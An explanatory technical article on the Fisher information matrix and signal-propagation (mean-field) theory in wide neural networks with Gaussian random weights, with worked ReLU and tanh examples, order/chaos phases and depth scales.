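# Fisher Information and Activation Statistics in Deep Networks with Gaussian Weights

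## Random-weight networks and the Fisher information matrix

A neural network's Fisher information matrix describes how much the network's predictions change when its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, change slightly. The matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so it is too large to calculate directly for most networks in use. But for wide networks whose weights and biases are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions, simple formulas predict the matrix's main eigenvalues from a few averages per layer. The same averages predict the typical size of the signals that travel forward through the network and of the gradients that travel back.

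Training normally starts from random weights, so the formulas describe a network at its first step, when a badly chosen variance or learning rate can already make training fail. Whether the formulas still hold after training is harder to determine and depends on how far the weights have moved.

### The network and its Gaussian draw

A fully connected network passes an input vector $x$ through $L$ layers of weights. Set $h^0 = x$. Unit $i$ of layer $l$ then computes

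$$u_i^l = \sum_j W_{ij}^l\, h_j^{l-1} + b_i^l, \qquad h_i^l = \phi(u_i^l).$$

The weighted sum $u$ is the unit's pre-activation, and $h$ is its activation. The function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity such as the ReLU, $\phi(u) = \max(0, u)$. The last layer does not apply $\phi$, so the network's $C$ outputs are $f_k = u_k^L$. This notation follows *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019), but other papers use different notation. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) uses $h$ for the pre-activation and $N$ for the width, while some later papers use $N$ for the number of inputs.

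Each layer has $M$ units. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/M$, and each bias comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The weights and biases are drawn once and then stay fixed, so running the network twice on the same input gives the same output.

The division by $M$ keeps signals at a size that does not depend on the width. Hold the activations of layer $l-1$ fixed. Then $u_i^l$ is a sum of $M$ independent Gaussian terms plus a Gaussian bias, so it is Gaussian too, with variance

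$$\operatorname{Var}(u_i^l) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (h_j^{l-1})^2 + \sigma_b^2 .$$

Dividing the sum of $M$ terms by $M$ turns it into an average, so a network of width 10,000 has pre-activations of the same typical size as one of width 100.

All the calculations use the same example, a ReLU network with $L=3$ weight layers, width $M=1000$, a single output, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. It receives $T=100$ inputs, each with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian components. Each weight has variance $2/1000 = 0.002$ and standard deviation about $0.045$. The mean squared component of an input is close to 1, so the pre-activations of the first hidden layer have variance close to 2. If each weight had variance 2 instead, the pre-activation variance would be about 2,000 in the first layer and about two million in the second.

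Large width also makes averages over a layer less random. The mean square of 1,000 standard Gaussian numbers typically differs from 1 by only about $0.045$, and the difference shrinks as the layer gets wider. In the limit of infinite width the average is a fixed number, so we can use a rule that computes each layer's average from the previous one instead of tracking millions of individual weights.

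Gaussian weights are convenient, and Poole and colleagues point out that independent Gaussians also have the highest entropy of any distribution with the same means and variances. Drawing weights this way adds no structure beyond those means and variances, so the network's average behavior comes from its depth, its nonlinearity and the two variances. This is a good reason to study such networks as a baseline, but it isn't evidence that trained weights are distributed this way.

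### From a likelihood to output gradients

Fisher information belongs to probability models, so the network first needs one. For regression the usual choice treats the output as the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance:

$$p(y \mid x;\theta) = (2\pi)^{-C/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert y - f_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all $P$ parameters. The negative logarithm of this density is the squared loss plus a constant, so fitting by least squares and fitting by maximum likelihood are the same thing. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of inputs, so that a pair $(x, y)$ has density $p(y \mid x;\theta)\,q(x)$, and let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of that density with respect to $\theta$. The Fisher matrix is the average of $s$ times its own transpose:

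$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[s\, s^{\top}\right].$$

The expectation runs over inputs from $q$ and over labels $y$ from the model itself. Real labels do not enter.

Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, simplify this in two lines. Write $y = f_\theta(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Since $q$ does not involve $\theta$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $\sum_k \varepsilon_k \nabla_\theta f_k$. Multiply it by its own transpose and average over the noise: $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k \varepsilon_{k'}]$ is 1 when $k = k'$ and 0 otherwise, so the cross terms vanish and

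$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k=1}^{C} \nabla_\theta f_k(x)\, \nabla_\theta f_k(x)^{\top}\right].$$

For squared loss, $F$ is the average outer product of the output gradients. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) derives the formula for classification with softmax outputs, which differs only in having a matrix of class probabilities between the gradients.

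A network with two parameters shows what the matrix contains. Let $f(x) = v\,w\,x$, a chain of two linear units, with $w = 1$ and $v = 2$, and take the two inputs $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The gradient with respect to $(w, v)$ is $(vx, wx) = (2x, x)$, and averaging its outer product over the two inputs gives

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The eigenvalue 5 belongs to the direction $(2, 1)$, which raises both weights. A small step along it, to $w = 1.02$ and $v = 2.01$, changes the product $vw$ from 2 to $2.0502$. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to $(1, -2)$, which raises $w$ and lowers $v$. A step to $w = 1.01$ and $v = 1.98$ changes the product only to $1.9998$, so the function hardly changes. Large networks have vast numbers of directions in which weight changes nearly cancel like this, and a central task of the theory is to work out how large the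 few remaining eigenvalues are.

The same gradients also give a much smaller matrix. Let $J$ be the matrix with $P$ rows and $CT$ columns in which each column is the gradient of one output for one input. Over a sample of $T$ inputs, $F = JJ^{\top}/T$. The neural tangent kernel is $J^{\top}J$, the matrix of inner products between gradients for pairs of inputs. Apart from the factor $1/T$ (and a rescaling of parameters that some kernel papers use), $F$ and $J^{\top}J$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The example network has just over two million parameters, so $F$ has about four trillion entries, while $J^{\top}J$ is 100 by 100. $F$ therefore has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues here, and all of them can be computed from the small matrix.

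### What F measures

The definition ties $F$ to the change in the model's output distribution. The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. For a small parameter change $d\theta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta + d\theta)\big) = \tfrac12\, d\theta^{\top} F\, d\theta + O(\lVert d\theta\rVert^3).$$

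*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on a popular approximation to $F$, derives this form from the Taylor series. Both of the 2019 papers by Karakida and colleagues omit the ½. This doesn't affect their eigenvalue formulas, which concern $F$ itself, but a KL divergence computed from an eigenvalue without the ½ will be twice as large as it should be.

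In the regression model the KL divergence is half the mean squared change in the output, which leads to a reading that needs no probability at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_{\theta + d\theta}(x) - f_\theta(x)\rVert^2 \approx d\theta^{\top} F\, d\theta .$$

For a small step $d\theta$, the mean squared output change is approximately $d\theta^{\top}F\,d\theta$, and the KL divergence is approximately half of that. The two-parameter network confirms both relations. The step $(0.02, 0.01)$ gives $d\theta^{\top}F\,d\theta = 0.0025$, the squared output change is $0.0502^2 \approx 0.0025$, and the KL divergence is half of that. An eigenvalue of $F$ is thus the mean squared output change per unit of squared distance moved along its eigenvector. This holds for any labels and any weights, trained or untrained.

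$F$ is also related to the curvature of the training loss, though under a condition that random networks do not usually meet. The curvature is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. For the loss $\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t \lVert y(t) - f_\theta(t)\rVert^2$, where $f_\theta(t)$ is the output for input $t$, differentiating twice gives

$$H = F - \frac1T \sum_{t}\sum_{k} \big(y_k(t) - f_{\theta,k}(t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta^2 f_{\theta,k}(t).$$

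The second term contains the residuals, the gaps between targets and outputs. They are zero when the network fits every training point exactly, and then $H = F$. In the small example, the network fits the targets $y = 2x$ exactly. With targets $y = 4x$, the residuals at the same weights are nonzero and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so it has no flat direction, although $F$ still has one.

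A freshly initialised network does not fit its data, so its $F$ is not its Hessian. Karakida and colleagues connect the two by treating the random weights as the true parameters, meaning that the network itself generated the targets. The Hessian at those weights is then exactly $F$, and zero-mean noise on the targets does not affect this result once it averages out over many samples. This model problem is legitimate and theorists use it often, but it describes the minimum of an idealised loss surface rather than the point where real training starts. Claims about "the loss landscape" that rest on $F$ at random weights need this qualification.

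### Three matrices and a disputed name

The expectation in the definition of $F$ is over inputs and labels, and different authors replace different parts of it with data. This produces three matrices, whose names vary between papers. The table follows the account of these differences in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019).

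| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics and Amari's line of work | Usual name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution $q(x)$ | From the model | Fisher | Fisher |
| A sample of $T$ inputs | From the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| A sample of $T$ inputs | As observed in the data | (none) | Empirical Fisher |

The Gaussian-weight formulas describe the matrix in the middle row, and from here on $F$ without a qualifier means that matrix. It tends to the matrix in the first row as $T$ grows, but they can differ noticeably when $T$ is small. If the two inputs in the example had been $0.5$ and $-1.2$, their mean square would have been $0.845$ instead of 1, and every entry of $F$ would have been multiplied by $0.845$. Inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution have a mean square of 1 on average.

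The observed-label matrix is a different kind of object, and no amount of data need bring it close to $F$. For squared loss with one output it equals

$$\tilde F = \frac1T \sum_t r(t)^2\, \nabla_\theta f(t)\, \nabla_\theta f(t)^{\top}, \qquad r(t) = f_\theta(t) - y(t),$$

so each input counts in proportion to its squared error. With targets $y = 4x$ the two-parameter network has $\tilde F = 4F$. With targets $y = 2x$, where the fit is perfect, $\tilde F$ is zero, while $F$ is unchanged and equals the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues make this their main objection to $\tilde F$ as a measure of curvature: it disappears exactly where $F$ becomes right. The two do converge at the minimum if the model can represent the true label distribution and there is enough data relative to its capacity, but a network large enough to fit its training set perfectly will rarely meet the second condition.

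They also tested substituting $\tilde F$ for $F$ in natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient step by the inverse of $F$. On a small linear regression problem (the Boston housing data), the steps based on $\tilde F$ at times pointed almost opposite to the true natural gradient. The substitution did well on the a1a classification set, but nothing guarantees that it will work in general. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already judged the observed-label matrix $\tilde F$ considerably less useful than $F$.

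Computing the observed-label matrix $\tilde F$ takes as much work as computing an unbiased estimate of $F$, which needs only one label sampled from the model for each input. With squared loss and a single output, no sampling is necessary, since one output gradient per input gives $F$ exactly. The observed-label matrix is still common. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) works mainly with it because optimisers already accumulate squared gradients, and *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, routinely calls it the empirical Fisher. Anyone comparing measured eigenvalues with the Gaussian-weight formulas should check which matrix the code computes.

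### "Mean field" in two senses

"Mean-field theory" is the name of both the infinite-width theory of random networks and a different theory about training. In physics, a mean-field approximation replaces the many interactions acting on one particle with an average. Both theories make a similar approximation but average different things.

In the theory of random networks, the weights are fixed. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) approximates each pre-activation by a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance. The theory tracks how this variance changes from layer to layer, so "signal-propagation theory" is a clearer name for it.

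The later theory describes how the neurons change during training. Its basic case is a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \frac1M\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$. Relabelling the neurons does not change this sum, so the output depends only on the distribution of the pairs $(a_i, w_i)$. Gradient descent updates every neuron, and at infinite width the distribution evolves according to a partial differential equation. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum post, credits this work to four groups active around 2018: Chizat and Bach; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. The writer knew this theory but had missed the signal-propagation theory entirely, and guesses that this was because the two share a name.

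In practice, the two theories differ in how they scale the output. With a prefactor of $1/M$ and a matching learning rate, individual neurons can move far and the network learns new features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) contrasts this with the $1/\sqrt M$ scaling, under which very wide networks stay near their starting weights and the tangent kernel stays fixed. The Gaussian draw described above gives output weights of size about $1/\sqrt M$, so it starts in the second regime. Results from one theory do not automatically apply to the other, even though both papers have "mean field" in the title.

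### From statistical neurodynamics to the Fisher matrix

The approach is older than deep learning. *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks* (Amari, Karakida and Oizumi, 2018) traces it to work by Rozonoer in 1969 and Shun-ichi Amari in 1970 and 1971, with mathematical foundations added in 1974 and 1977. Amari called it statistical neurodynamics. He wanted to derive the overall activity of a randomly connected network without tracking each neuron, much as statistical mechanics derives temperature from the motion of molecules without tracking each one. The early titles in the bibliography of *Deep Learning in Random Neural Fields* (2022) concern nets of threshold elements and then of "analog neuron-like elements". The 1970s work already included a law for how the distance between two signals changes from one step to the next.

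In 2016, Poole and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to deep feedforward networks, with a law for the overlap between two inputs that is equivalent to Amari's law for distance. They attributed their tools to the physics of high-dimensional chaos, so the view that their work descends from Amari's is partly Amari's own. Later that year, Schoenholz and colleagues extended the method to gradients and used it to predict how deep a network can be and still train. Amari's group then applied the method to the Fisher matrix. Amari and colleagues studied the matrix's block structure in 2018, and the two papers by Karakida and colleagues derived statistics of its eigenvalues, first for regression and then for softmax classification and the tangent kernel.

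The order of the calculations follows from the form of a single gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial W_{ij}^l} = h_j^{l-1}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u_i^l},$$

an activation from the forward pass times a derivative from the backward pass. The activations therefore come first and the backward derivatives second. Their layer averages combine into the eigenvalues of $F$, which in turn help to set learning rates and to judge normalisation methods and approximations to the natural gradient. All of this assumes infinite width, so corrections for real widths come next. Last come the tests on trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent Gaussian draws.

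## Computing activation statistics layer by layer

The Fisher matrix depends on the forward pass through two kinds of average: the mean square of a layer's activations for one input, and the mean product of its activations for two inputs. For inputs $a$ and $b$, write

$$\hat q_a^l = \frac1M\sum_i \big(h_i^l(a)\big)^2, \qquad \hat q_{ab}^l = \frac1M\sum_i h_i^l(a)\,h_i^l(b).$$

Physicists call layer-wide averages of this kind order parameters.

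### The forward recursion

With the activations of layer $l-1$ held fixed, each pre-activation of layer $l$ is Gaussian for any one input. For two inputs, the same weights multiply two different lists of activations, so $u_i^l(a)$ and $u_i^l(b)$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances and covariance are

$$q_a^l = \sigma_w^2\,\hat q_a^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad q_{ab}^l = \sigma_w^2\,\hat q_{ab}^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2 .$$

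This step is exact for layers of any width. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, a primer for mathematicians, describes it as the starting point of virtually every analysis of random networks.

The approximation concerns $\hat q_a^{l-1}$, which every unit in layer $l$ shares and which is random because it depends on the earlier weights. At finite width, two units in the layer are dependent even if their own weights are independent, because a draw that makes the shared variance large makes both units large. Hanin (2021) points this out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, correcting Radford Neal, who studied wide networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s and wrote that two units fed by independent weights are independent. In the running example, redrawing the first layer's weights changes $\hat q^1$ by about 7 per cent, and the same change applies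 to every unit in the second layer.

Large width removes this shared randomness. The average $\hat q_a^{l-1}$ runs over $M$ units that depend on each other only weakly, and Hanin's primer gives a bound under which its variance shrinks like $1/M$. In the limit the average equals its expected value. That value is an integral over a Gaussian variable, because the pre-activations behind it are Gaussian:

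$$\hat q_a^l = \int Dz\; \phi\big(\sqrt{q_a^l}\,z\big)^2, \qquad Dz = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz .$$

Substituting this into the expression for the next variance gives the variance map,

$$q_a^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2 \int Dz\; \phi\big(\sqrt{q_a^l}\,z\big)^2 + \sigma_b^2 .$$

The overlap map needs two Gaussian variables with the right correlation. Let $c^l = q_{ab}^l/\sqrt{q_a^l q_b^l}$ and build the pair from independent standard Gaussians $z_1$ and $z_2$:

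$$q_{ab}^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2 \int Dz_1 Dz_2\; \phi(u_a)\,\phi(u_b) + \sigma_b^2,$$

$$u_a = \sqrt{q_a^l}\,z_1, \qquad u_b = \sqrt{q_b^l}\,\Big(c^l z_1 + \sqrt{1-(c^l)^2}\,z_2\Big).$$

The calculation starts with $\hat q_a^0$, $\hat q_b^0$ and $\hat q_{ab}^0$, which are computed from the two inputs. The linear formula converts them to $q^1$, and the maps are then applied once per layer.

As the hidden widths grow to infinity at fixed depth, the network's output tends to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The same recursion gives its covariance for inputs $a$ and $b$, which is $q_{ab}^L$. Separate outputs become independent in this limit, but at finite width they all depend on the same fluctuations in the last hidden layer.

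### ReLU in closed form

For most nonlinearities the integrals need a computer, but for the ReLU they have simple answers. Half of a zero-mean Gaussian's mean square comes from positive values, so $\hat q^l = q^l/2$ and

$$q^{l+1} = \tfrac12\sigma_w^2\, q^l + \sigma_b^2 .$$

For the overlap of two inputs of equal size, $\hat q_{ab}^l = \tfrac12 q^l f(c^l)$. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, find $f$ by differentiating twice. The first derivative $f'(c)$ is twice the probability that both pre-activations are positive, which gives $f'(0) = \tfrac12$. The second derivative is $1/(\pi\sqrt{1-c^2})$. Integrating back, with $f(1)=1$, gives

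$$f(c) = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\arcsin c\Big) + \frac{c}{2}.$$

When the bias variance is zero, $f$ maps one layer's correlation directly to the next.

Here, "correlation" means the mean product divided by the root mean squares, without subtracting the means. In the running example, where $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, two independent inputs have a correlation close to 0. The predictions are as follows.

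| Layer | Pre-activation variance $q$ | Activation size $\hat q$ | Correlation before $\phi$ | Correlation after $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Second hidden layer | 2 | 1 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| Output | 2 | – | 0.494 | – |

The activation size stays at 1 because the weight variance of 2 makes up for the half that the ReLU discards. A third hidden layer would bring the correlation to 0.605. The correlation first jumps from 0 to 0.318 because ReLU activations are never negative, so they have a positive mean even when the inputs are unrelated. A Gaussian of variance 2 has mean $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.564$ after the ReLU, and the product of two such means is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$.

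### What is Gaussian, and over what

The theory predicts that, for a fixed input and a single network, the 1,000 pre-activations in a layer look like draws from a Gaussian. It also predicts that if the whole network is redrawn many times with the same input, the pre-activations of any one unit in that layer look like draws from the same Gaussian. Both predictions are easy to test with a histogram. Poole and colleagues rely on this agreement, which physicists call self-averaging, when they replace an average over units with an integral.

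The theory predicts a non-Gaussian histogram for post-ReLU activations. In the example, half of them are exactly zero and the other half follow the positive side of a Gaussian. Over all activations, the mean is 0.564 and the variance is 0.682.

If one unit of the second hidden layer in a fixed network is evaluated on many independent inputs, the histogram of its values has a variance of about 1.36, while the theory's variance over random networks is 2. Two unrelated inputs have correlation 0.318 at this layer, so $0.318\times 2\approx 0.64$ of the theory's variance comes from an offset that is the same for every input but differs between units. At the output the shared part is $0.494 \times 2 \approx 0.99$, so about half of the variance over random networks comes from a constant that each network adds to all its predictions. On real datasets of images or sentences, the histogram also need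 not be Gaussian at any layer.

### Fixed points

A deep network applies the maps many times, so their long-run behavior is what matters. A fixed point of the variance map is a value $q^*$ that the map leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby values move towards it.

The ReLU's variance map is a straight line with slope $\sigma_w^2/2$. When $\sigma_w^2<2$, the variance converges to $\sigma_b^2/(1-\sigma_w^2/2)$, and when $\sigma_w^2>2$, it grows without bound. When $\sigma_w^2=2$ and the bias is zero, every variance is a fixed point, so the network preserves the size of its input. If the bias variance is positive at this same $\sigma_w^2$, each layer adds $\sigma_b^2$ and the variance keeps growing with depth.

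Bounded nonlinearities such as tanh behave differently because they squash large signals. With zero bias, a tanh network shrinks every input toward zero when $\sigma_w^2<1$. When $\sigma_w^2>1$, it expands small inputs and contracts large ones until both settle at the same non-zero size. Just above this threshold, the settled variance is proportional to $\sigma_w^2-1$. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to compare deep networks with other systems near a phase transition. Any non-zero bias variance keeps the signal from vanishing, even when the weights are small.

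Poole and colleagues stated more generally that for any monotonic nonlinearity the variance map is concave, which leaves room for only one stable non-zero fixed point. This is false. Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, constructed a counterexample,

$$\phi(x) = x\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{\omega}\sin(\omega\ln|x|)\Big),$$

an increasing function that ripples around the identity and, for suitable variances, has infinitely many stable fixed points. With $\omega=6$ and $\delta=0.99$, an input that starts near variance 2.3 can settle at about 0.8 or about 6.5, depending on which side it starts. Nobody is likely to use this function in a network. It does mean that a new activation function needs its variance map plotted before anyone assumes that all inputs end up at the same size.

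### Order, chaos and the edge between them

Take two nearly identical inputs whose sizes have settled at $q^*$. A small difference $d_j$ in the pre-activations of one layer becomes $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(u_j)\,d_j$ in the next. Square this and average over the weights and units, and the mean squared difference turns out to grow by the factor

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\int Dz\;\phi'\big(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\big)^2 .$$

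$\chi_1$ is also the slope of the correlation map at $c=1$ once the sizes have converged. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is a fixed point for every choice of variances, but its stability depends on $\chi_1$.

If $\chi_1<1$, small differences between two inputs shrink with depth and their correlation tends to 1, so a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, where $\chi_1>1$, small differences grow, and the correlation settles at some value $c^*<1$ that does not depend on the inputs' initial similarity. The edge of chaos is the boundary $\chi_1=1$, which for tanh is a curve in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Chaos here means sensitivity to the input. The network has finitely many layers and no ongoing dynamics, so the chaos is at most transient, as in the paper's title.

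For the ReLU the edge is a single point, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, which is the running example's setting. Hayou and colleagues call it a weak edge of chaos because the settled variance there depends on the input. The ReLU also lacks the chaotic phase of tanh and similar activations, in which inputs pull apart. With zero bias, multiplying all the weights by a constant rescales the signals without changing their correlation, so $f$ is the same for every $\sigma_w^2$ and the correlation always rises towards 1. When $\sigma_w^2>2$, small differences grow by a factor of $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$ per layer, but the signals grow equally fast, so the differences never become large relative to them.

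### How many layers it takes

A network with a few dozen layers may never reach its fixed point, so the speed of approach matters as much as the destination. Schoenholz and colleagues expand both maps around their fixed points and find exponential decay,

$$|q^l - q^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_q}, \qquad |c^l - c^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_c}.$$

The depth scales $\xi_q$ and $\xi_c$ are the numbers of layers over which the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e\approx 2.7$. They come from the slopes of the maps at their fixed points:

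$$\xi_q^{-1} = -\ln\Big[\chi_1 + \sigma_w^2\int Dz\;\phi''\big(\sqrt{q^*}z\big)\,\phi\big(\sqrt{q^*}z\big)\Big],$$

$$\xi_c^{-1} = -\ln\Big[\sigma_w^2\int Dz_1Dz_2\;\phi'(u_a)\,\phi'(u_b)\Big],$$

with $u_a$ and $u_b$ at size $q^*$ and correlation $c^*$. In the ordered phase $c^*=1$ and the second formula reduces to $-\ln\chi_1$. At the edge, $\ln\chi_1=0$ and $\xi_c$ becomes infinite.

Solving the maps numerically for a tanh network with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ gives one case in each phase and one at the edge.

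| | $\sigma_w^2$ | $q^*$ | $\chi_1$ | $c^*$ | $\xi_q$ (layers) | $\xi_c$ (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Edge | 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite |
| Chaotic | 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

In the ordered network, two inputs soon become almost indistinguishable. In the chaotic network, a pair of unrelated inputs and a pair of near-copies both end at correlation $c^*=0.30$. For the near-copies, the gap $1-c$ first grows by about 21 per cent per layer and then levels off. The biases keep $c^*$ above zero here because they add the same amount to both inputs at every layer.

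The edge value $\sigma_w^2 = 1.76$ comes from a procedure that Hayou and colleagues give for smooth nonlinearities. Choose $\sigma_b^2$, start from $q=0$ and repeat

$$q \leftarrow \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\int Dz\,\phi(\sqrt q z)^2}{\int Dz\,\phi'(\sqrt q z)^2}$$

until $q$ stops changing. Then $\sigma_w^2$ is one over the final denominator.

In the table, signal size settles much faster than correlation, even at the edge. For tanh, $\phi''\phi$ is never positive, which pulls the slope of the variance map well below $\chi_1$. At the ReLU's edge this correction vanishes, and signal size does not settle at all. Whether signal sizes settle within a few layers therefore depends on the nonlinearity.

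When $\xi_c$ is infinite, the correlation still rises to 1, but more slowly than exponentially. Hayou and colleagues show that at the edge $1-c^l$ falls like $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$ for the ReLU and like a constant divided by $l$ for tanh, where the constant is about 6.2 at the edge point in the table. For the ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, iterating $f$ from 0 gives a correlation of about 0.95 after 20 layers and 0.996 after 100. For a tanh network at its edge, the correlation would still be near 0.94 after 100 layers. The ReLU network converges faster because the ReLU's kink at zero gives $f$ an infinite second derivative at $c=1$, which bends the map away from the diagonal more sharply. The example network has only two hidden layers, so it is far from this limit.

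Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the edge. Schoenholz and colleagues considered two copies of the same input passing through different random masks. If each unit survives with probability $\rho$ and the bias is zero, then once the sizes have settled, a single layer lowers the copies' correlation $c$ from 1 to $\rho$. So $c=1$ is no longer a fixed point, and $\xi_c$ stays finite for every weight variance.

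These phases attract attention mainly because the same $\chi_1$ governs gradients on the way back, and so affects whether a deep network trains.

### Tests of the maps

Poole and colleagues compared the maps with simulated tanh networks of 1,000 units per layer. Sizes and correlations in individual random networks fell close to the predicted curves, even without averaging over draws. Sizes typically settled within about 4 layers and correlations within about 20. This is good evidence for the theory at that width, although tanh is a well-behaved nonlinearity and the inputs were artificial.

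Schoenholz and colleagues checked the predicted depth scales by iterating the recursions themselves, with $\sigma_w^2$ from 0.1 to 3 and $\sigma_b^2$ from 0.01 to 0.3, and found that exponentials with those scales fit well. This confirms the expansion around the fixed point, but it does not test whether a finite network follows the recursions.

Wolinski and Arbel found clearer discrepancies when they passed images through finite networks. They used 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and averaged over 1,000 random draws of networks at the edge of chaos. Correlations rose towards 1 as predicted, except in ReLU networks of width 10. But the rate depended on width. Going from 10 to 100 units slowed the rise for tanh and sped it up for ReLU. The infinite-width maps do not include width as a variable, so they cannot produce either effect.

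Another experiment tested whether a unit's pre-activation is Gaussian over random draws of the weights, using one image and 10,000 random networks of 100 layers. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For tanh, the test rejected a Gaussian distribution at width 10 but not at 100 or 1,000. For ReLU, it rejected one at all three widths.

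The ReLU result is less of a concern for the running example, which has 3 layers, because the tested networks had 100 and a test with 10,000 samples can detect small departures from a Gaussian. These departures come from the shared variance in the derivation above. Given the previous layer, a pre-activation is exactly Gaussian, but its variance changes from draw to draw, and a mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than any one of them. Each layer adds to the mixing, so the effect depends on depth relative to width. Finite-width corrections account for this effect.

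### Curvature and the power of depth

Poole and colleagues developed the maps to study expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent. They wanted to know whether typical deep networks compute functions that shallow ones cannot, or whether only a few specially built examples do. They sent a circle of inputs through a random network and measured how the circle's shape changed.

Two quantities describe the shape. The squared stretch $g$ is the squared distance travelled in a layer, per unit, for a small step around the circle. The curvature $\kappa$ is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a point, rescaled by the square root of the width. Once the sizes have settled,

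$$g^l = \chi_1\, g^{l-1}, \qquad (\kappa^l)^2 = \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2} + \frac{(\kappa^{l-1})^2}{\chi_1}, \qquad \chi_2 = \sigma_w^2\int Dz\;\phi''\big(\sqrt{q^*}z\big)^2 .$$

If each layer only stretched the curve linearly, $\chi_2$ would be zero. The curvature would fall at the same rate as the length grew, so the total turning of the tangent would stay at one full rotation. In a chaotic tanh network, the nonlinearity adds new bends at every layer as fast as stretching flattens the old ones. Curvature approaches a constant while length keeps growing, so the total turning grows exponentially with depth.

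The chaotic network in the table has $\chi_2\approx0.83$. Ten more layers stretch a circle at the settled size to about 2.6 times its original length, and the resulting curve's tangent turns about nine times as much as the circle's did. Simulations with 1,000 units matched the predicted growth of length and curvature.

A network with one hidden layer and a bounded increasing nonlinearity can lengthen the curve only up to a limit that, per unit, grows as the square root of the width. This limit holds for any first-layer weights, random or trained. A random deep network exceeds it with high probability once it is deep enough, which improves on earlier results that relied on particular hand-built functions. Poole and colleagues also fitted output weights to reproduce a random target function along the circle. Deeper networks fitted it better, but widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000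 units did not reduce its error on the fast-varying parts.

A long, tangled curve does not by itself make a useful function. The result describes what random features make available, and the exponential growth occurs in the chaotic phase, where gradients are a problem. The result also does not apply to the running example. The ReLU's second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it is infinite, so $\chi_2$ has no finite value.

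### Does it matter that the weights are Gaussian?

Much of the calculation does not depend on a Gaussian distribution. The formula $q^l = \sigma_w^2\hat q^{l-1}+\sigma_b^2$ requires only independent weights with mean zero and the stated variance. For the ReLU, the next step requires only symmetry, because positive values contribute half the mean square of any variable symmetric about zero. The ReLU's size map is therefore exact on average over networks, at every width, if the weights and biases are drawn from symmetric distributions. The ReLU's overlap map does depend on the Gaussian form, as do both maps for nonlinearities such as tanh.

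When the weights are not Gaussian, the argument relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever their distributions. Hanin's 2021 paper proves that deep networks converge to the same kind of Gaussian process whenever the weights have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. The proof first treats Gaussian weights beyond the first layer and then replaces them with general weights.

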